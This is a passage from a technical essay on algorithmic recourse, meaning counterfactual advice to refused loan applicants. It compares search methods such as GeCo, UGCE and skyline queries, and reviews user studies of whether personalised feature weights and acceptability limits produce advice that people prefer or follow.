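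These results concern the worst case, and they do not settle the question for numerical features or causal models. Finding the best counterfactual for an ordinary loan application may be easy, as solving the integer programmes of Ustun and colleagues was. Artelt and colleagues suggest accepting a reasonable counterfactual instead of the best one, as most software already does.

Schleich and colleagues show how fast such software can be with detailed constraints. Their system, GeCo, lets an analyst write rules such as "age can only increase" or "if education rises, age must rise by more than four years". Analysts can also group features, such as education and income, so that the search uses only combinations that occur in the data. The genetic search begins with the person's own profile and tries changes to one group of features before it combines several. It scores every approved candidate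 by its distance and ranks all unapproved ones below them. To save time, the program stores only the values that differ from the original profile and simplifies the classifier in advance by filling in the features that stay fixed. Together, these techniques made the search up to five times faster.

On a single decision tree, GeCo took under 300 milliseconds per explanation on average and was 20 times faster than MACE, a system that uses a logic solver. For a random forest, MACE needed about half an hour per explanation. GeCo's explanations were also closer to the original profile on average, and on credit card data they changed 1.27 features, compared with 3.39 for MACE. Simple rules made GeCo 19% to 32% faster by shrinking the search space. If-then rules reduced that gain, but GeCo was still 10% to 19% faster with all its rules than with none. GeCo's published distance has no personal weights,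 but they could be added to its scoring without changing the search.

People tend to discover their constraints only after seeing a suggestion. If the applicant rejects the first recommendation and adds a rule, most systems restart the search. *UGCE* (Fragkathoulas and Pitoura, 2025) instead keeps the previous candidates, repairs those that break the new rule, and continues from there. Its genetic search scores candidates by weighted distance, the number of changed features and whether the model classifies them as approved. Fragkathoulas and Pitoura compared restarting with repairing on five datasets, using random forests.

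| Dataset (people) | Time, restart | Time, repair | Success, restart | Success, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (166) | 22 s | 18 s | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| HELOC (365) | 37 s | 31 s | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| COMPAS (505) | 39 s | 29 s | 93.1% | 47.9% |
| Adult census (2,049) | 4.2 min | 2.7 min | 99.6% | 79.6% |
| California census (20,203) | 58 min | 22 min | 99.99% | 57.4% |

Fragkathoulas and Pitoura attribute the failures to the search getting stuck near its old answers after a rule changes. Repairing instead of restarting saves an average of about a tenth of a second for each of the 20,203 people in the California data, which an applicant would not notice, but more than four in ten lose their recommendation. A sensible compromise is to repair first and restart only after a failure. If a restart takes the average time, this would take about 47 minutes on the California data, compared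 with 58 for restarting for everyone, but about 49 seconds on COMPAS, compared with 39.

The success rates also depend on the rules. In another test, users added a fixed feature, a range and a direction of change one after the other. Repairing succeeded for 99.99% of people in the California data, but the run took between 145 and 174 minutes.

### What the benchmark measures

*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 such methods on four datasets, with up to 50 refused people per test. It records the share of recommendations that succeed, the plain L2 distance, the number of changed features, the average distance to the five nearest people in the training data, and the running time. None of these measures includes a feature weight, personal or otherwise.

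By the inequality above, an exact method that follows personal weights can at best match an exact equal-weight method in the distance column. The closest to such a method in the benchmark is Yadav and colleagues' method, which looks for a set of recommendations to suit many simulated people. On census incomes with a linear model, its average distance is 0.51, against 0.08 for Wachter and colleagues' method. But Wachter and colleagues' method succeeded for only 68% of people, while Yadav and colleagues' succeeded for everyone, so the two averages also cover different groups. The benchmark doesn't measure what the simulated people wanted, so the comparison can't show whether the longer distance came with any benefit to them.

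Yadav and colleagues' method took between 96 and 116 seconds per test on the COMPAS, credit and census data. That is about two seconds per person, which is acceptable for explanations sent by letter but slow for a web page. Wachter and colleagues' method took under a second per test on linear models, but between 8 and 40 seconds on neural networks.

Weights appear only in a small check of whether the benchmark's version of Wachter and colleagues' method behaves as described. Ahmed and colleagues ran it on a simple two-feature problem with and without scaling by the median absolute deviation. Both runs reached the desired output, but scaling cut the change in the more heavily penalized feature from 0.238 to 0.003. This confirms that weights steer the search in the intended direction, which matters because of the confusion over the direction of Mc Grath and colleagues' multipliers. Ahmed and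 colleagues acknowledge that distance is only a proxy for how achievable a change is, and that judging this often requires tests with people.

### Searching without weights

Some methods avoid the dispute over distances by not fixing weights. Wang and colleagues, for example, proposed listing the unbeaten changes, which they call the skyline. The skyline contains the L1 recommendation for every set of positive weights, because a beaten change always has a higher weighted total than the change that beats it. A lender could compute the skyline once and use it for any positive weights the applicant chooses, including ones she revises later.

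It also contains changes that are not optimal under any weights. Suppose the applicant could gain three units of income, repay three units of debt, or do two units of each. With weights *a* and *b*, the mixed plan has a total of $2(a+b)$, while the lower of the two single-feature totals is at most $1.5(a+b)$. A weighted L1 search therefore never returns the mixed plan, though it would be the only option for someone who can manage no more than two units of either.

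To find the skyline, Wang and colleagues take real people whom the model accepted and replace the features that cannot change with the applicant's own. They discard any profile that the model no longer accepts. They then draw a straight line from the applicant to each remaining profile, sample points along it, and drop every point that another beats. To save time on large datasets, they use cluster centres instead of individual people, but the clustering needs its own distance measure. The method can miss skyline points that do not lie on the lines.

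Without weights, most of the extra work falls to the reader, who has to choose from a list of unbeaten changes. Among 1,000 working changes, if the size of the change in one feature were unrelated to the size in the others, about 7 would be unbeaten with two features, 29 with three and 158 with five. The list is likely to be longer in practice, because a smaller change in one feature tends to require a larger change in another. Wang and colleagues therefore let users query the list like a database. In their example, a woman first asks for plans that raise her salary by at most $1,000. She notices that some of these raise only her credit points, which she finds easier, so she asks for plans with no salary change and at most 100 more credit points, and chooses among three. The software works without her weights, but she has to know what to ask for and do the weighing herself.

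Ideal-point selection picks one candidate from the list. The software finds the best value that any candidate achieves on each criterion, combines these values into an imaginary ideal, and returns the real candidate closest to it. This takes little computing time once the list exists. But if the criteria are the changes in each feature, the ideal is usually the applicant's present profile, with nothing changed. The method then returns the candidate closest to that profile, which is the same recommendation as the equal weighting it was supposed to replace.

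When plans are compared on broader criteria, such as distance and implausibility, rescaling the criteria implicitly weights them. Suppose plan A has a distance of 1 and an implausibility score of 4, and plan B has 3 and 2. If the list also contains a plan with 9 and 1.9, and the software rescales each criterion to run from 0 to 1 across the list, B lies closest to the ideal of 0 on both. If the third plan instead has 0.9 and 12, A lies closest. The third plan determines which of the other two ranks higher, even though hardly anyone would choose it in either case.

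A lexicographic search needs only a ranking of the features by how hard they are to change. It first minimizes the change in the hardest feature, then, among the plans that tie, minimizes the change in the next hardest, and continues down the ranking. It returns a single recommendation. It takes up to one search per feature, so perhaps four where a weighted method needs one. On Budde and colleagues' loan data, it would reduce the share of people told to change their hardest feature to the 16% who have no other plausible route, without losing any successful recommendations.

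The search minimises changes in ranked order, so it never makes a larger change to a higher-ranked feature in order to make smaller changes to lower-ranked ones. If the applicant ranks income as hardest to change, then savings, then debt, the search returns a debt repayment of £6,000, even if she would prefer to earn £2,000 more and repay £1,000 less. The software could let each stage exceed its minimum by some tolerance, but someone would then have to decide how much extra income is worth how much less debt, which is the information a weight supplies.

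## Whether people prefer the weighted recommendations

Weighted recommendations usually require larger changes, measured by unweighted distance, so they are worth computing only if people prefer them. Few researchers have tested whether people do. In a 2021 survey cited by Choudhury and colleagues, Keane and colleagues found that 21% of studies of counterfactual methods included a user evaluation, and 7% used one to compare methods. Choudhury and colleagues ran two user studies, one with weights they chose and one with weights fitted to each participant.

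### Weights chosen by the researchers

They invented 100,000 loan applications with five features: income, credit score, type of employer, level of education and loan amount. They drew each feature independently, approved the half that scored highest on their own formula, and trained a decision tree that reproduced those decisions in 99% of test cases. For each refused application, they looked for nearby branches of the tree that end in approval and identified the changes needed to reach them. They discarded odd results, such as a recommendation to earn less.

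For the pilot, the researchers picked 20 refused applications and two recommendations for each. One was closer by plain distance, and the other was closer by a distance weighted by how hard the researchers thought each feature was to change. Twenty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, paid $3 each, chose the more acceptable recommendation in every pair. On average, they chose the one favoured by the weights only 36% of the time and the other 64% of the time, so the fixed weights matched their preferences less well than no weights. With about 400 choices, the gap is too large to be explained by chance in the answers, although every choice involved the same 20 pairs and the same set of weights.

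The workers' written reasons suggest what went wrong. One worker would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than borrowed less, but the weights implied the opposite. Simply counting the changed features predicted about 69% of the choices, slightly more than the plain distance did.

Better shared weights did not help much. For the next study, Choudhury and colleagues based the weights on the pilot participants' own rankings. Most people chose the option those weights favoured between 40% and 60% of the time, which is about what would be expected by chance.

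### Weights fitted to each person

For the main study, researchers recruited 43 people through student mailing lists at a US public university, personal contacts and social media, and 41 finished. Each had two one-hour video calls with a researcher and received a $30 gift card. In the first call, participants imagined themselves as the refused applicant in 25 scenarios, chose between two recommendations in each and explained why. The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry model to fit a separate set of weights to each person's choices.

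In the second call, each participant saw 15 more refused applications, each with two recommendations. One was closer by plain distance and the other by that participant's own weights. On average, people chose the weighted one 80.2% of the time. Of the 41 participants, 22 chose it in more than 80% of the scenarios and 31 in at least 70%. Only two mostly preferred the plain option, and they still chose the weighted one 40% of the time.

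This is good evidence that people differ in stable ways, at least from one call to the next, and that 25 answers capture much of the difference. Budde and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are more satisfied with a system, and trust it more, if it asks for their preferences. That effect cannot explain the result here, because the same person judged both options and any goodwill from being asked would apply equally to both.

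However, the 80% applies only where the two distances disagree. Suppose a bank's plain and weighted searches give different advice to 30% of refused applicants. Switching to weights would give 24% of refused applicants advice they like better and 6% advice they like less, while the other 70% would get the same advice. Choudhury and colleagues do not report how often the two distances disagreed in their data, and invented applications could not show how often they would disagree at a real bank.

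The researchers also didn't test the fitted weights against anything simpler. With five features, one question makes it easy to predict the choices of someone who would always rather borrow less. Asking people to rank the features takes a minute and might have worked nearly as well as 25 comparisons. Another team also can't reproduce the weights exactly, because the researchers don't report how they shifted the fitted strengths to make them usable as weights.

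Ten other scenarios in the second call tested whether people prefer round numbers. Each offered an exact figure, such as raising a $5,000 income to $5,257.29, and a rounded one, such as $5,500. Choudhury and colleagues expected people to prefer the rounded figures because they are easier to take in, but participants chose them 50.6% of the time. One participant preferred "better numbers rather than nicer looking numbers". This suggests that lenders would not make their recommendations more appealing by rounding, though the exact figures may have been easy to take in because there were only five features.

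### Limits beyond which people refuse

In the pilot, some workers had picked a recommendation only because the other asked for a change they considered unacceptable. Choudhury and colleagues defined an acceptability threshold as the amount of change in one feature beyond which a person rejects the whole recommendation, whatever the feature's weight.

They looked for these limits in nine scenarios per person. Suppose a participant preferred raising their income from $5,000 to $5,500 to cutting the loan from $10,000 to $9,000. The interviewer would then raise the income target to $6,000, $6,500 and so on, without changing the loan option, until the participant switched to the smaller loan or refused both. If they accepted $8,000 and refused $8,500, their limit on income was between the two. If they switched, the interviewer would start increasing the cut in the loan instead. People's limits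 varied widely, and they gave practical reasons for them.

Switching from the higher income to the smaller loan is weak evidence of a limit, because a weighted distance without limits predicts it too. As the income target rises, its weighted total eventually passes that of the smaller loan. Weights alone can't explain why someone would refuse both, but even then the limit might apply to the total effort the loan is worth to them, not to a single feature. The interviews can't fully separate these two kinds of limit, though many of the reasons people gave were about one feature.

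The researchers used these findings to build a two-stage model of how people choose. In the model, a person first discards every recommendation that exceeds any of their limits, then chooses the remaining one with the smallest distance under their own weights. The researchers tested the model on the 32 of the 369 threshold scenarios (nine for each of 41 people) in which both options had been acceptable. It correctly predicted 27 of these choices, or 84%.

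That figure comes from 32 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%, and it can't be distinguished from the 80% that weights achieved without any limits. The first stage also remains untested, because the researchers had kept only the cases in which that stage discards nothing. They report a 34% improvement over plain distance, but this compares 32 choices from the main study with choices made by different people in the pilot. They acknowledge that they tested the model on the data that inspired it and that the result may partly reflect overfitting.

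The other 337 scenarios are more informative. In each, the participant found at most one of the two options acceptable, so in more than nine cases out of ten, weights weren't needed to choose between acceptable options. Perhaps the interviewer's step-by-step questions encouraged people to refuse. But if the proportion is roughly right, it also affects how to interpret the 80%. Participants in those 15 scenarios had to pick one of two recommendations, and they may sometimes have picked the less bad of two they would never have followed.

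Choudhury and colleagues point out that a real lender does not have to infer the limits, because applicants can state them and the search can treat them as hard constraints. Applying the limits during the search is better than applying them afterwards. Suppose the applicant in the loan example, with her weights of 3, 1 and 2, will repay at most £5,000 of debt. The two-stage model discards the £6,000 repayment and predicts that she will choose to earn £12,000 more, at a weighted total of 3.6. A search constrained by her limit from the start would recommend repaying £5,000 and earning £2,000 more, for a total of 1.85.

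The setting was simple, with only loan applications and features that varied independently of one another. The sample probably included many students, few of whom were applying for such loans in real life. An older applicant with children and a mortgage might have firmer limits, or less consistent preferences across 25 questions.

### Whether people accept nearby advice

Whereas Choudhury and colleagues asked people to compare recommendations, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, had people rate them one at a time. They based the recommendations on the participants' real profiles. They recruited 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan and had no existing loans. Participants imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income and gave 16 facts about themselves, such as education,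 job position, working hours and English test score. Two weeks later, all of them received a rejection and five recommendations.

Each recommendation was the profile of a real person from a pool of 4,057. One differed on the fewest features, one was the closest by plain distance, and the researchers picked the other three at random to get a spread of distances. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether each recommendation was a reasonable explanation for the rejection and whether they would carry it out. The researchers dropped 72 ratings of recommendations that included a change the participant called impossible, which left 1,738.

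The researchers measured distance by the number of changed features and by the total size of the changes. Neither measure had a detectable effect on whether people accepted a plan as an explanation (p = 1.00 and p = 0.35), but willingness to act on the plan depended on both (p < 0.001). Willingness was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the changes grew, and then levelled off.

The comments help to explain the split. Small changes looked doable but seemed a poor reason for refusing a loan. One person, whose plan was to move from a junior college education to a university degree, asked "That's it?" and rated it 2 out of 7 as an explanation. Another, whose plan changed ten features, including a promotion from ordinary employee to company president, rated it 7 because "the career is too different".

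The doubters were right, because the imaginary lender refused any loan of more than a quarter of the applicant's income and everyone had asked for a third. Nobody could have got the loan by working from home for two more hours a day. Tominaga and colleagues never disclosed the lender's rule, and they left income out of the profiles so that it would not appear in every recommendation. The null result therefore applies to people's judgments of explanations that omit the real reason, and it may not hold for explanations that include it.

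Later papers tend to cite whichever half of the study suits them, but the result for willingness is more useful here. Unweighted distance predicted willingness to act over the short range in which a search would normally look. The flat part of the curve comes largely from the random plans, which no sensible search would return. The flatness also fits the idea that people have limits, because once a plan is unacceptable, making it longer changes little. Tominaga and colleagues recommend firm upper limits on distance. Ratings also varied considerably between people, but they did not test whether personal weights would account for the variation.

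*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tested more generally whether the standard measures match people's ratings of explanations. In the study, 167 people rated counterfactuals for predictions about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each of the 85 explanations received about 24 sets of ratings on questions such as whether it was understandable and satisfying. Across all 85, the plain distance, the number of changed features and four other measures had almost no correlation with the combined rating (below 0.1 in size). The exception, with a correlation of 0.31, was a score for how much closer the changed profile lies to its new class than to any other. Models that combined several measures also predicted the ratings poorly.

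Larger and more numerous changes had a clear negative correlation with some of the ratings only on the mushroom data. Liedeker and colleagues interpret this as a preference for small changes. But their scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so the correlation would indicate a preference for larger changes unless they reversed the scale first. Either way, readers don't have to make the changes to the mushroom themselves, so their ratings reflect how good an explanation seems and hardly reflect effort, which feature weights are meant to capture.

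### When people prefer advice that serves them worse

People can also prefer the recommendation that leaves them worse off. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, tested this by giving participants information that the system lacked. Participants acted as careers advisers to students who had been rejected for an internship. Each student's CV rated four skills from 0 to 5 stars. The adviser could recommend up to four courses over three semesters, and each course added one star. The student was short of money and risked eviction, so the adviser had to get them accepted as soon as possible. Participants earned a larger bonus the sooner the student was accepted.

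The decision came from a logistic regression on the four skills, which did not include when the courses ran. In some tasks, the student could complete the recommended courses in two semesters. In others, they took three, although a different successful combination would have taken two. Every participant saw both kinds of task and both explanations being compared.

The first experiment compared a counterfactual, the nearest CV that the model would accept, with a ranked list of the three most important skills, similar to the principal reasons that US lenders have to give. The second experiment replaced the counterfactual with a bar chart of the skills' importance, and the third replaced it with a pair of counterfactuals. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers analysed data from 100, 100 and 102 participants.

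| Compared with the ranked list | Students accepted | Semesters needed, awkward schedule | Participants who preferred it to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| one counterfactual | 78.5% (list 77.2%) | 2.90 (list 2.47) | 74% |
| bar chart | 81.0% (list 79.2%) | 2.62 (list 2.52) | 76% |
| two counterfactuals | 88.1% (list 72.3%) | 2.95 (list 2.36) | 75% |

The semester averages cover only successful applications, all of which took two or three semesters. So with an awkward schedule, roughly nine in ten successful plans based on one counterfactual took three semesters, compared with about half of those based on the list, a large effect (r = −0.61). With a convenient schedule, plans based on one counterfactual were slightly faster, averaging 2.00 semesters against 2.08 for the list. Two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate considerably, but students with awkward schedules still had to wait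 longer.

Most participants followed the counterfactual. They liked that it was specific, and three-quarters preferred it. Participants who had only the ranked list mentioned the timetable more often when they explained their choices, and worked around it.

Upadhyay and colleagues designed the awkward schedules to conflict with the counterfactual, so the experiments show that such harm can happen, but not how often. The participants were choosing for invented students. The search for the nearest CV gave a star in every skill equal weight, so the experiments didn't test weighted advice. A student who gave the system her timetable as limits (at most one more star in statistics by the summer, say) could have got the two-semester plan from the same search. But the researchers doubt that any system can capture every circumstance that matters to someone, and a search can only apply the limits that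 people think to mention.

Their finding also weakens the case for judging recommendations by whether people prefer them. Choudhury and colleagues' participants chose the weighted option 80% of the time, but they were judging how the advice looked to them that day. An applicant may be too optimistic about getting a raise or have forgotten a cost that will come up in three months. Weights learned from her choices would build the same mistake into the advice, and she would probably still prefer that advice.

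### Whether anyone follows the advice

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, score recourse by multiplying whether a person follows the recommendation by the benefit of following it, then averaging over people. Upadhyay and colleagues measured something like the benefit, in an invented setting. To study whether people follow recommendations, researchers have only asked them what they would do or which option they prefer. None of these studies checked later whether participants had changed anything, and no bank had refused them the loans in question. It is unknown whether refused applicants follow weighted advice more often than unweighted advice.

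Preferences could overstate the difference. If an applicant finds both recommendations out of reach, she may pick the weighted one every time and follow neither. They could also understate it, because a plan that looks slightly easier might be the one she keeps up for a year. The weights may also go out of date. Choudhury and colleagues tested theirs in a two-day study, but paying off a debt or finding a better job can take months, and a person's circumstances may change in that time.

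A bank could test whether weighted recommendations help by randomly giving refused applicants either plain or weighted ones and recording who is approved later. If 20% of applicants succeed with plain advice and 25% with weighted advice, the trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Only applicants whose plain and weighted recommendations differ are informative, so if they make up 30% of the total, the bank would need to enrol about 3,600 per group. It would have to collect everyone's preferences before assigning groups, because it can't tell whose recommendations differ until it knows their weights. A third group, whose members state only their limits, would show whether asking for weights works better than a much shorter questionnaire.
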